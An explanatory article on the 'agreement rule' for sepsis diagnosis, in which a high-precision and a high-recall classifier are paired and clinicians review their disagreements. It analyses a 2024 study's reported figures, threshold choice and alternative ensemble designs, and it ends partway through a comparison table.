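# Combining a high-precision and a high-recall classifier so that clinicians review the disagreements

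## What the method does and the measures used to judge it

The agreement rule divides diagnostic work between software and clinicians. Two classifiers, programs that sort patients into positive and negative for a condition, process data from the same patient. The high-precision classifier rarely raises a false alarm but misses many cases, while the reverse is true of the high-recall classifier. The hospital accepts the result when the two agree, and a clinician decides when they differ. In *Improving Machine Learning Based Sepsis Diagnosis Using Heart Rate Variability*, Balaji, Sun and Somalwar (2024) proposed this rule for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. They called it "manual ensembling" (an ensemble is a combination of several models).

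Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) had earlier argued in *Second opinion needed* that a medical model should abstain when its prediction for a patient is uncertain, much as a physician asks a colleague about an unusual case. This approach is called selective prediction. A model *f* produces the answer for patient *x*, and a selection function *g* scores how far to trust that answer. The system outputs *f(x)* if *g(x)* reaches a chosen threshold *h* and abstains otherwise. Several published methods derive *g* from an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The agreement rule is cruder, setting *g* to 1 when a second classifier gives the same answer and 0 when it does not.

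### The trouble with a single threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the hospital picks the threshold above which a patient counts as positive. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows this with data on 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The test was PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland. A threshold of 0.05 caught 99.6% of the clinically significant cancers but cleared only 3% of the men without one. At 0.08 the figures were 98% and 16%, and at 0.15 they were 72% and 57%.

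Sepsis alerts have the same problem on a much larger scale. The Epic Sepsis Model version 2 scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and its maker reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. When each score was counted separately, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found similar results at three Boston-area hospitals,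 where the model caught 62% of cases and produced six false alerts for every true one.

A lower threshold would catch more of the patients with sepsis but multiply the false alerts, which clinicians have little time to handle. Raising the threshold would reduce that workload but delay treatment for more patients.

In principle, the relative harm of false positives and false negatives should determine the threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Choosing advanced surgery at a probability of 10% or more means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. But clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. They agreed that advanced surgery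 was excessive below 5% and that conservative surgery was insufficient above 40%, but disagreed about the cases in between. Those cases are natural ones to leave to human decision, but a single threshold does not separate them from the rest.

### One patient and four pairs of answers

Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department with a fever and a fast heart rate. The high-recall classifier calls her positive because her score on it clears its low threshold. The high-precision classifier calls her negative because her score on that one falls short of its high threshold. Because the classifiers disagree, she joins the review queue, and a clinician examines her and decides. If both had called her positive, she would have been an agreed positive, or if both had called her negative, an agreed negative, and the rule would not have required a clinician to check.

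The table below sorts 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, by the pair of answers they receive.

| High-recall classifier | High-precision classifier | With sepsis | Without sepsis | All | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 49 | 9 | 58 | Agreed positive |
| Positive | Negative | 41 | 171 | 212 | Clinician decides |
| Negative | Positive | 1 | 1 | 2 | Clinician decides |
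| Negative | Negative | 9 | 719 | 728 | Agreed negative |
| | **Total** | **100** | **900** | **1,000** | |

In 212 of the 214 disagreements, the high-recall classifier gives a positive result and the high-precision classifier a negative one, because the hospital set the first to be lenient and the second to be strict. About one in five of these patients has sepsis, so reviewing them takes real diagnostic work.

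The opposite disagreement, in which the strict classifier labels a patient positive and the lenient one does not, is odd. It cannot occur if the two classifiers are one model with two thresholds, because a score above the higher threshold is also above the lower. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyses that simpler design, in which people review the cases that score between the two thresholds and a fixed review budget limits the number of these cases.

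Two separately trained models can produce the opposite pair because they may weigh the same patient's data differently. Balaji and colleagues compared two of their models, one built from decision trees and one a neural network, and found that different heart-rate features dominated the predictions of each. A patient with an extreme value on a feature that only the strict model weighs heavily could therefore produce the opposite pair. Missing data are another plausible cause. The developer of the Epic model advises hospitals to disregard its scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. At the sites that Wong and colleagues studied, this exclusion removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis. A clinician who sees the opposite pair should probably check the input data before interpreting the models' outputs. If the pair occurs often, one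 of the thresholds is probably wrong.

### The measures

A confusion table counts a classifier's correct and incorrect answers, separately for positives and negatives. In the table above, the high-recall classifier has 90 true positives (49 + 41), 180 false positives, 10 false negatives and 720 true negatives. The high-precision classifier has 50 true positives, 10 false positives, 50 false negatives and 890 true negatives. The standard measures are all ratios of these counts.

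| Measure | Definition | High-recall classifier | High-precision classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of positive results that are correct | 90/270 = 33% | 50/60 = 83% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of patients with the condition whom the classifier calls positive | 90/100 = 90% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition whom the classifier calls negative | 720/900 = 80% | 890/900 = 99% |
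| Negative predictive value | Share of negative results that are correct | 720/730 = 98.6% | 890/940 = 94.7% |
| False omission rate | Share of negative results that are wrong | 10/730 = 1.4% | 50/940 = 5.3% |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 10%. Coverage is the share of patients whose cases are settled without review because the two classifiers agree, here (58 + 728)/1,000 = 78.6%. The review rate is the remaining 21.4%. Coverage does not measure whether the agreed answers are right. Both classifiers are wrong about 18 of the agreed patients, calling nine people with sepsis negative and nine without it positive, and clinicians review none of these 18 cases.

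Van Calster and colleagues distinguish measures conditional on the patient's true state (recall and specificity) from those conditional on the classifier's answer (precision and negative predictive value). The distinction is useful because, when the decision is due, the clinician knows the classifier's answer but not the patient's true state. A doctor looking at a negative result on which both classifiers agree wants to know how often such results are wrong, which is the false omission rate.

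All these figures also depend on how a case is defined and what counts as one result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that one model's precision varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. The unit of counting matters at least as much for a model that rescores patients throughout the day. Tuttle and colleagues found a precision of 14.5% when they counted each hospital stay once, using its highest score, but only about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, when they assessed predictions hour by hour. Two classifiers can be sensibly compared only if both are judged with the same definition and the same unit.

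### Why precision depends on prevalence

Recall uses only the patients with sepsis. Doubling the number of healthy people in the department changes nothing in that column, so recall stays where it was. Precision mixes the two columns, since its denominator contains the true positives from one and the false positives from the other. Monaghan and colleagues give the relation as

precision = (recall × prevalence) / [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

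For the high-recall classifier above, with recall of 90% and specificity of 80%, this gives a precision of 33% at a prevalence of 10%. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* uses a test with the same recall and specificity. Its precision falls from 82% when half the patients have the condition to 19% when one in twenty does, while its negative predictive value rises from 89% to 99%.

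The study by Wong and colleagues found this effect in real hospitals. With recall fixed at 60%, the model had a specificity of 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Precision was still lower at MetroHealth, 20% against 26%, because sepsis was less than a third as common there (1.8% of encounters against 6.4%). A classifier can therefore be called "high-precision" only for a given population. If the invented classifier were used in a department where 2% of patients have sepsis, with the same recall and specificity, its precision would drop from 83% to about 48%.

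Low prevalence also makes a classifier's negative results look better. In that imagined department with 2% prevalence, the high-precision classifier would miss half of all sepsis cases, yet its negative predictive value would be 99%, compared with 98% for calling every patient negative.

Arithmetically, recall is independent of prevalence only as long as the kind of patient stays the same, and places with more disease often have older or sicker patients. Tuttle and colleagues split their results by age at one fixed threshold. Among patients under 34, prevalence was 0.7%, recall 35% and specificity 99%. Among those over 69, prevalence was 7.0%, recall 67% and specificity 68%. Precision was higher in the younger group (23% against 14%) despite the lower prevalence, because false alarms were so much rarer. A hospital therefore cannot assume that recall from a published study will carry over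 to its own patients.

### Three uses of the rule

When both classifiers make the same error, the harm depends on what the hospital does with answers they agree on. The most extreme option is to act on those answers without review. The closest existing example is software that reports chest X-rays as normal with no radiologist involved. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that this removes the safeguard of a human report and the usual audits of discrepancies between readers. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the "normal" films as a check. UK law currently forbids the practice because it requires a human operator to sign the report.

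In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which two independent AI devices read each image and the final decision favours the patient. They estimate that this saves 40.4% of costs, compared with 43.7% for one device, and expect the second reading to eliminate clinically significant errors. That expectation is too strong, because it would hold only if the two devices never missed the same abnormality. In the invented emergency department, nine people with sepsis would go untreated and no one would have a reason to look at them again.

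A hospital can instead use the rule to order a worklist, with agreed positives first, disagreements next and agreed negatives last. A clinician still sees every patient. US regulation defines a class of radiology software along these lines. Under the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". According to the Federal Register (2020), standard care remains the default for all cases, and faster review of prioritised images is an example of effective triage. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, describes the devices as providing no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. When a worklist is used this way, a false negative from both classifiers delays the patient's review. That delay can still be serious for sepsis, and the patient is missed if staff never reach the bottom of the list.

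A hospital can also use the agreement rule to choose which alerts interrupt a clinician. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two children's emergency departments where a score above the threshold showed a nurse an interruptive alert and triggered a sepsis huddle, a short team meeting about the patient. Under the agreement rule, an alert would interrupt only when both classifiers flagged the patient, and disagreements would wait on a list. In the invented example, this would cause 58 interruptions, compared with 270 from the high-recall classifier alone, but 41 patients with sepsis would depend on someone opening the list promptly.

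If both classifiers give a false negative, there is no alert and the patient stays under ordinary care, no worse off than before unless staff start to treat the lack of an alert as reassurance. If both give a false positive, staff hold an unnecessary huddle and alert fatigue grows. The false positive can also do harm later if the hospital mutes further alerts for that patient. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the model became little better than chance at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, probably because early false alarms had muted later, useful alerts.

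## The sepsis study that proposed the method

Balaji and colleagues built their classifiers from a public dataset of emergency patients with suspected sepsis, which Kuan-Fu Chen of Chang Gung University released in 2020. In 538 of its 4,314 cases (12.5%), the patient met Sepsis-3, the current consensus definition of sepsis. Each case consists of 57 features describing the heart rate and its variability, the small changes in the time between heartbeats. Infection can disturb these changes before other symptoms appear, and a computer can calculate the features from an ordinary electrocardiogram (ECG). The models used no blood tests, temperature or blood pressure.

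### The models

The study set aside 20% of the cases for testing. Of these 863 patients, 108 had sepsis, the same share as in the training data. The study trained two kinds of model, both made of many decision trees. A random forest pools the votes of trees built independently, while XGBoost builds its trees in sequence so that each one corrects the errors of earlier trees.

The researchers gave each kind of model five different selections of the 57 features. One selection came from Boruta, an algorithm that makes shuffled copies of the features and keeps an original only if it consistently predicts better than the best of the copies. A statistical test then removed one feature, which left 41. The researchers also set each model three ways with the F-beta score, which can favour precision or recall. Two kinds of model, five selections and three settings gave 30 classifiers.

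The table shows the classifier with the best balance of precision and recall, the one with the highest precision and the one with the highest recall. The patient counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Setting | Model | Precision | Recall | Sepsis cases caught (of 108) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | XGBoost | 76.0% | 73.1% | 79 | 25 |
| Favouring precision | XGBoost | 100% | 42.6% | 46 | 0 |
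| Favouring recall | Random forest | 35.0% | 90.7% | 98 | 182 |

None of the 30 classifiers exceeded 80% on both precision and recall, so the researchers tried pairing a high-precision classifier with a high-recall one. The agreement rule was one of the ways they combined the two. They do not state which classifiers they used for this rule.

### Reconstructing the results

Balaji and colleagues report a recall of 82.5%, an accuracy of 72.07% and a disagreement rate of 26.76% for the agreement rule, but not the patient counts behind these figures. Because the counts must be whole numbers, very few combinations fit all three percentages. The table below gives counts reconstructed on that basis, which the authors have not confirmed.

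| | With sepsis | Without sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed positive | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| Agreed negative | 10 | 575 | 585 |
| Disagreement (review queue) | 51 | 180 | 231 |
| **Total** | **108** | **755** | **863** |

In a test set of 863 patients, 231 disagreements give a disagreement rate of 26.77%, which matches the published figure if that figure was truncated rather than rounded. The two classifiers then agreed on the other 632 patients. An accuracy of 72.07% corresponds to 622 correct answers out of 863, so the classifiers must have been wrong about 10 of the 632 patients they agreed on.

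The recall of 82.5% implies that at least seven of the 10 errors were missed cases. This figure must cover only the septic patients on whom the classifiers agreed, because 89 of all 108 patients with sepsis would be 82.4% and 90 would be 83.3%. Only two splits of the 10 errors give 82.5%. If all 10 were missed cases, recall was 47 out of 57. If seven were missed cases and three were false alarms, it was 33 out of 40.

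The published results for the individual models favour the first split. Every classifier tuned for precision caught at least 46 patients with sepsis. If only 33 septic patients were agreed positives, the lenient classifier must have missed at least 13 whom the strict one caught, which should be rare. The first split is also close to what the two most extreme classifiers in the previous table would produce. If the random forest flagged everyone whom the strict XGBoost model flagged, the pair would have 46 agreed positives, 10 septic patients among the agreed negatives and 234 disagreements. But no pair in the published tables gives exactly 47, 10 and 231, so the authors may have used a model or threshold that they did not list. Their code is online and the dataset is public, so someone could settle the question by rerunning the analysis.

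### What the figures mean for patients

The accuracy of 72.07% is lower than the 87.5% that would come from calling all 863 patients negative, because the study counted every disagreement as a wrong answer, although the rule is meant to send those patients to a clinician. Among the patients on whom the classifiers agreed, accuracy was 622 out of 632, or 98.4%. Most of these patients were easy to get right, since calling all 632 negative would have scored 91.0%.

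The 10 errors are more serious than an accuracy of 98.4% suggests. The two classifiers agreed on 57 patients who had sepsis, and they missed 10 of them, or more than one in six. Under the rule, no clinician would review these 10 patients.

The review queue contained 51 of the 108 patients with sepsis, more than the 47 the rule identified by itself, so its results depend heavily on how accurately the clinicians review them. Perfect reviewers would find all 51, bringing the total to 98 and recall to 91%. Reviewers who caught 80% would find about 41, bringing the total to 88 and recall to about 81%.

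The rule can fairly be compared with the balanced XGBoost model, which caught 79 patients with 25 false alarms and needed no reviews. With reviewers who catch 80%, the rule would find about nine more patients but require 231 reviews, or roughly 26 for each additional patient. If reviewers caught fewer than 32 of the 51 (63%), the rule would find fewer patients than the single model. They would also have to clear at least 155 of the 180 patients without sepsis to keep false alarms at or below 25. These conditions are demanding for patients on whom two models disagreed, and the study has no data on whether clinicians could meet them.

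### Whether agreement "can be trusted"

Balaji and colleagues call the rule a feasible clinical tool because "instances of model agreement can be trusted (0.825 recall)". Recall among agreed patients is a poor basis for that claim, since it can fall even when no additional patient goes without review. Suppose the strict classifier had flagged only 20 of the 47 agreed positives. Clinicians would have reviewed the other 27, and the classifiers would still have missed the same 10 patients, but recall among agreed patients would have fallen from 82.5% to 67%.

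The error rate among answers on which both classifiers agree is a better test, and in the reconstructed table it differs between positives and negatives. All 47 patients whom both classifiers labeled positive had sepsis. Of the 585 whom both labeled negative, 10 had sepsis, a false omission rate of 1.7%. This is well below the 12.5% of all test patients who had sepsis, so a negative from both classifiers is informative. A rate of 1.7% might be acceptable for moving patients down a worklist that a doctor will finish within the hour. It would be harder to justify no longer investigating sepsis at that rate, because a doctor had already suspected an infection serious enough to consider sepsis in these patients.

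The patient numbers are also small. With 47 of 57 patients caught, the 95% confidence interval for recall among agreed patients is about 71% to 90%. The interval for the false omission rate is 0.9% to 3.1%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the observed one.

All the agreed positives had sepsis, but the study included only 755 patients without sepsis, and a sample of that size is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%. In a department where 2% of patients have sepsis, that rate would lower the precision of agreed positives to about 65%, assuming the same share of septic patients were still agreed positives.

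These intervals cover only the chance involved in drawing 863 patients from one dataset. They do not account for differences between hospitals, which were large for the Epic model, and the authors did not test the rule on outside data. The authors also leave the inclusion criteria to the dataset's creator. They call the entries both "patient cases" and "records", and do not state whether the same person could appear more than once. If so, a random split could have put one person's data in both the training and test sets, which would make the results look too good.

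The choice of classifiers may also have inflated the results. The authors report doing all the tuning on the training data, but the published results for all 30 classifiers come from the test patients. If they chose the pair from those results, they chose partly on luck, and a new sample would probably show somewhat lower precision for the strict classifier and somewhat lower recall for the lenient one.

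### An unexplained test set

The study's best result came from a different model, a neural network with a precision of 85.1% and a recall of 76.3%. The table of its correct and incorrect answers covers 1,079 patients, 135 of them with sepsis. That is 25% of the dataset, although the authors describe a 20% test set. The April 2024 draft by Balaji and colleagues contains the same table but does not mention a split, so the 20% figure was added later.

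The discrepancy does not affect the reconstruction. The figures for the agreement rule cannot come from the larger set, because no whole number of patients out of 1,079 gives an accuracy of 72.07% or a disagreement rate of 26.76%. The tree models' recalls also fit 108 septic patients, not 135.

Testing the neural network and the other models on different patients weakens the comparison between them. The network's test may also have overlapped with its feature selection. If the authors chose its features on the 80% training set, as their description implies, only 863 patients were outside that set, so at least 216 of the network's 1,079 test patients would have been used to choose its features. The effect on the results may be small, because choosing features uses less information than training a model. Still, the network's lead over the tree models is not reliable evidence that it performs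 better.

### Evidence since and around the study

The study appears to have had little influence. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists the paper by Balaji and colleagues only as a preprint. Searches for its title find no later work that cites it or repeats the experiment, though such searches can miss citations. The evidence for the agreement rule in sepsis therefore comes from a single test set, with 57 septic patients if the reconstruction is right.

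The evidence for heart rate variability is also weaker than Balaji and colleagues suggest. They write that their results corroborate an earlier Dutch study of its value, *Predicting deterioration of patients with early sepsis at the emergency department* (van Wijk, Quinten and colleagues, 2023). That study tested how well heart rate variability predicted which patients with early sepsis would get worse, which is a different task from detecting sepsis. It compared heart rate variability with qSOFA, a quick bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a patient who deteriorated had a higher score than one who did not, was 0.754 for heart rate variability and 0.775 for qSOFA. The difference was not significant. Balaji and colleagues describe the accuracy of qSOFA as questionable but do not test their own models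 against it, so it might have done as well as either classifier on the same patients.

No clinician took part in the 2024 experiment, so nobody reviewed the 231 disagreements. The authors did not measure how long reviews would take or whether doctors would accept the answers on which the classifiers agreed. They argue that hospitals already have the equipment, since ECG machines are common. A later pilot of a different tool gives some idea of the practical difficulties. In *A Heart Rate Variability–Derived Decision Support Tool for Prognostication in Emergency Department*, Seely, Barnaby and colleagues (2026) tried Sepsis Advisor on 71 patients with suspected infection at two emergency departments in Ottawa. The system combines heart rate variability with any available results from three blood tests to predict whether a patient will deteriorate within 72 hours.

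The team obtained usable recordings from 65 of the 71 patients (92%), and the other six recordings were too noisy. Recording took 25 minutes on average and happened 5.4 hours after the patient arrived, by which time staff had ordered blood tests. A research pilot may start recordings later than routine care would, but the delay matters because the method's main attraction is early warning. Only four patients deteriorated, too few to show whether the predictions were accurate.

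Seely and colleagues also interviewed 20 physicians, who saw the system's reports only after the patients' treatment decisions. Eleven saw a definite or potential benefit, seven were unsure and two saw none. Eleven wanted evidence that the tool was valid. Eight thought a risk score might prompt a second look at a patient who had seemed to be doing well, which is close to what reviewers do under the agreement rule.

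The Ottawa team excluded patients with pacemakers, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heartbeat) and other abnormal rhythms, because the system cannot analyse their heart rate variability. A hospital using the 2024 classifiers would probably have the same limitation. Clinicians would have to assess these patients, and those whose recordings fail, without classifier results, in addition to reviewing the 27% of patients on whom the classifiers disagree.

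## Building the two classifiers and choosing how to combine them

A hospital that builds its own pair of classifiers should divide its labelled patients into three groups before training starts. The largest group is for training the models, another (the calibration set) is for choosing the thresholds, and the third is for one final test. All of a patient's records should go in the same group, and each group should have about the same share of sick patients.

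Choosing the thresholds requires a separate set of patients because a model's scores on its training patients overstate how well it performs. A forest of 1,000 decision trees can nearly memorise those patients, giving high scores to the sick ones and low scores to the healthy ones. It separates new patients less well, so a threshold that caught 90% of cases in the training data will usually catch a smaller share of new cases.

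The number of sick patients in the calibration set limits how exactly anyone can set a threshold. If the set contains 108 septic patients, as the sepsis study's test set did, a threshold that catches 97 of them has an observed recall of 90%, but the true recall could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Statistical guarantees for thresholds account for this uncertainty.

Once the thresholds are set, the hospital freezes both models, the list of input features and the rules for missing data, and then tests the two classifiers as a pair. If someone moves a threshold after a disappointing result, the test patients have been used for calibration, and a fair test needs new ones. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, followed this order when they built CoDoC, a system that decides when to hand a medical image to a clinician.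 For UK mammograms, they fitted it on 12,169 cases, used another 48,586 to choose between versions and used the test set only once.

### Choosing thresholds with the F-beta score

Balaji and colleagues set their thresholds with the F-beta score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

A β above 1 favours recall and a β below 1 favours precision. Written in patient counts, the score is

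F-beta = (1 + β²) × true positives / [(1 + β²) × true positives + β² × missed cases + false alarms].

Each missed case adds four times as much to the denominator of the Fβ score as a false alarm when β is 2, and a quarter as much when β is 0.5.

The table shows three versions of the score for three settings of the sepsis study's XGBoost model, all using the same features. The F0.5 and F2 values are calculated from the published precision and recall.

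| Setting | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100% | 42.6% | **0.788** | 0.597 | 0.481 |
| Balanced | 76.0% | 73.1% | 0.754 | **0.745** | 0.737 |
| Lenient | 56.0% | 86.1% | 0.602 | 0.679 | **0.777** |

Each version of F-beta is highest at a different setting. Lowering a threshold flags more patients, which raises F-beta only if the share of the added patients who are sick exceeds the current F-beta divided by (1 + β²). Going from the strict to the balanced setting adds 58 flagged patients, of whom 33 (57%) have sepsis. Raising F0.5 would require a share above 0.788/1.25, or 63%, so F0.5 is highest at the strict setting. Going from balanced to lenient adds 62 patients, of whom only 14 (23%) have sepsis. That is below the 37% needed to raise F1 but above the 15% needed to raise F2, so F1 is highest at the balanced setting and F2 at the lenient one.

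The required share depends on the prevalence and on how well the model already performs. This is a weakness because a hospital that chooses β = 2 has not fixed how many false alarms it will accept per extra case. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently with their clinical utility*, illustrate the problem with four hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. They assume that clinicians would do 10 to 20 biopsies to find one cancer. On that assumption, the best test has 99% recall and 47% specificity, but F1 ranks it last and ranks a test that misses 40% of cancers first. Setting β to 3 corrects the ranking at this prevalence, but it ranks the wrong test first when the prevalence falls to 12.5% and clinicians accept at most 10 biopsies per cancer.

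Choosing β also doesn't fix the recall or precision the hospital will get. In the sepsis study, recall ranged from 77% to 91% across the ten lenient tree models (β = 2), and precision ranged from 73% to 100% across the ten strict ones (β = 0.5). The model with 77% recall missed 23% of cases, which makes it a poor choice for the high-recall half of a pair.

### Targets, costs and class weights

A hospital can set each classifier's threshold by choosing a target recall or precision. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children with suspected or confirmed infection* describes a model that uses a light sensor's reading of the pulse to predict deaths, with a threshold chosen to catch at least 80% of high-risk children. The high-recall classifier would use the highest threshold that reaches the target recall on the calibration set, and the high-precision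 classifier would use the lowest threshold that reaches the target precision.

The precision target is harder to set reliably. A strict classifier flags few patients, so one false alarm can move its measured precision by several points. The measured precision also holds only at the calibration set's prevalence. The strict XGBoost setting flagged 46 patients, too few to distinguish a precision of 100% from one of 95%.

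Neither kind of target accounts for how much harm an error does. Suppose a missed case does *M* units of harm and a false alarm does *F*. For a patient whose probability of disease is *p*, the expected harm is *p* × *M* from a negative result and (1 − *p*) × *F* from a positive one. The positive result is better when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits Elkan with deriving this kind of threshold in 2001.

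Assel and Vickers recommend using the same exchange rate to judge models by net benefit, which is the number of cases found minus the number of false alarms weighted by their relative harm. At nine to one, the lenient XGBoost setting has a net benefit of 93 − 73/9, equivalent to finding about 85 cases with no false alarms. The balanced setting has a net benefit of 76 and the strict one 46.

The agreement rule also allows review, which takes an amount *r* of clinicians' time. If reviewers were always right, the hospital should accept a negative result when *p* is below *r*/*M* and a positive one when *p* is above 1 − *r*/*F*. With *M* = 50, *F* = 5 and *r* = 1, it would review everyone with a probability between 2% and 80%.

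Reviewers make mistakes, and this changes the upper threshold a great deal. If they miss 10% of sick patients and wrongly call 10% of healthy ones positive, the same calculation puts the thresholds at about 3% and 37%. Above 37%, treating the patient at once does less expected harm than sending the case to a reviewer, who might dismiss a real illness. A hospital that sets its high-precision classifier very strictly therefore relies on its reviewers to recognise patients who are already quite likely to be ill.

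Cost-based thresholds work only if the scores are true probabilities for the local population. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a threshold rule that adjusts scores for the local prevalence before applying the costs. If a model was trained where 12.5% of patients have sepsis, the adjustment lowers a predicted probability of 80% to 36% in a department where 2% do.

Class weights, which make errors on the rarer class count more during training, distort the probabilities further. Balaji and colleagues used them as well as F-beta. Their dataset has seven patients without sepsis for every patient with it, so balanced weights make each septic patient count about seven times as much. A model fitted perfectly to the weighted data would give a score of 50% to a patient whose real probability of sepsis was 12.5%.

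*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that correcting for class imbalance made logistic regression no better at ranking patients and led it to strongly overestimate risk. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) notes that moving the threshold of a well-calibrated model can often raise recall as much as these corrections do, without retraining. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) defends weighting because it often makes 0.5 a suitable threshold, so nobody has to estimate one. This is little help to a hospital that needs two thresholds and has a calibration set to find them.

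Weights do little harm if the hospital chooses its thresholds by F-beta or by a target, because inflated scores lead to higher thresholds. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* combines weights with a default threshold of 0.3 and advises users to choose their own on local data. The best plan for most hospitals is probably to set a recall target for the high-recall classifier and a precision target for the high-precision one, then use the cost calculation to check whether the resulting review queue makes sense.

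### One model with two thresholds

The simplest pair is one model with two thresholds, where patients who score between the thresholds go to review. The drawback is that the strict classifier can never flag a patient whom the lenient one has missed. In the invented emergency department of 1,000 patients, the lenient classifier missed 10 people with sepsis and the strict one raised 10 false alarms. If both classifiers were one model, they would share all 20 errors. Two separate models shared 18, because each contradicted one of the other's mistakes. Using separate models therefore exposed two errors and increased the number of reviews from 210 to 214.

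The sepsis study allows a rough comparison on real patients. From their description, the XGBoost settings appear to use one trained model with different thresholds. If so, the strict and lenient settings already form a nested pair.

| | One XGBoost model, two thresholds | Published pair (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed positives, all with sepsis | 46 | 47 |
| Patients with sepsis among the agreed negatives | 15 | 10 |
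| Review queue | 120 | 231 |
| Patients with sepsis in the queue | 47 | 51 |

The published pair missed five fewer septic patients than the single model but needed 111 more reviews, or about 22 for each additional patient caught. Lowering the single model's threshold would also have sent some of those patients to review, perhaps with fewer reviews overall. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to widen the single model's band until it sent 231 patients to review, then count the remaining errors. They did not report this, so their results give no reason to prefer two models.

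The band does not guarantee large savings either. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* used one model's uncertainty to decide which MRI scans radiologists needed to read. This cut the workload by 20% at one centre and 10% at another, but only when specificity was allowed to fall by up to 10 percentage points. With a limit of 5 points, the benefit was not statistically significant at any of the three centres.

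### What a second model must add

A second model is worth adding if it makes different mistakes from the first, but training the same kind of model again on the same data may not produce one. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) trained 50 neural networks for each of several diagnoses, varying only the random starting values. On chest X-rays, all 50 networks agreed on every patient, although their F1 score for pneumothorax (air around the lung) was only 0.63. Reviewing disagreements would therefore have caught none of their errors. In hospital records of other illnesses, the networks all agreed on 86% of patients, and reviewing all the rest raised F1 only from 0.70 to 0.73.

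Disagreement was more useful when the same researchers diagnosed heart attacks from discharge summaries. Referring about half the patients raised F1 for the rest from 0.74 to 0.90. Random restarts can therefore help in some tasks, but a hospital has to check this on its own data, which it can do by testing for shared errors.

A second classifier adds more when it uses a different source of data. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER, a sepsis model that reads structured records such as vital signs and laboratory results. COMPOSER raises an alarm by itself when its score reaches 0.75. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, the language model extracts signs and symptoms from the clinical notes, and a calculator ranks the possible diagnoses. The system raises an alarm only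 if severe sepsis is among the five highest-ranked diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

In stored records, precision rose from 22.6% for COMPOSER alone to 52.9% for the combination, while recall hardly changed, going from 72.9% to 72.1%. The researchers then ran the system with the same thresholds at two emergency departments. Over 754 visits, the combination had a precision of 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and recall was 70.8% for both. When the language model judged sepsis from the notes alone, its recall was only 34.4% and its precision 35.1%. It improved the combination because it used information that COMPOSER did not, in the cases where COMPOSER was least certain.

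Using several models may also help when the software moves to a new hospital. Konuk, Welch and colleagues compared seven ways of deciding which ovarian ultrasound cases to refer to doctors in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, using data from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. At familiar hospitals, a plain network with a cut-off on its confidence did as well as an ensemble of networks (0.394 and 0.390 out of a possible 0.5 on a summary of joint performance). At two hospitals left out of the training data, the ensemble was slightly ahead (0.380 against 0.368). They caution that a threshold chosen at one set of hospitals may not suit another, which applies to either design.

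One model with two thresholds is the sensible starting point because it needs only one set of inputs, one validation and one monitoring programme, and it still produces an answer when the data for a second model are missing. A pair of models should replace it only if, at the same review rate, the pair leaves fewer errors unreviewed in patients whose data were not used to build or choose the models. Using different data for the second model is the most promising way to achieve this. Different features or training methods are easier to try but less certain to help.

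### Letting software settle the disagreements

Hospitals can also combine models without the agreement rule. The alternatives differ in who or what decides the unclear cases and in the data they need.

| Method | What settles unclear cases | Data needed after training the models | What a clinician can see |
|---|---|---|---|
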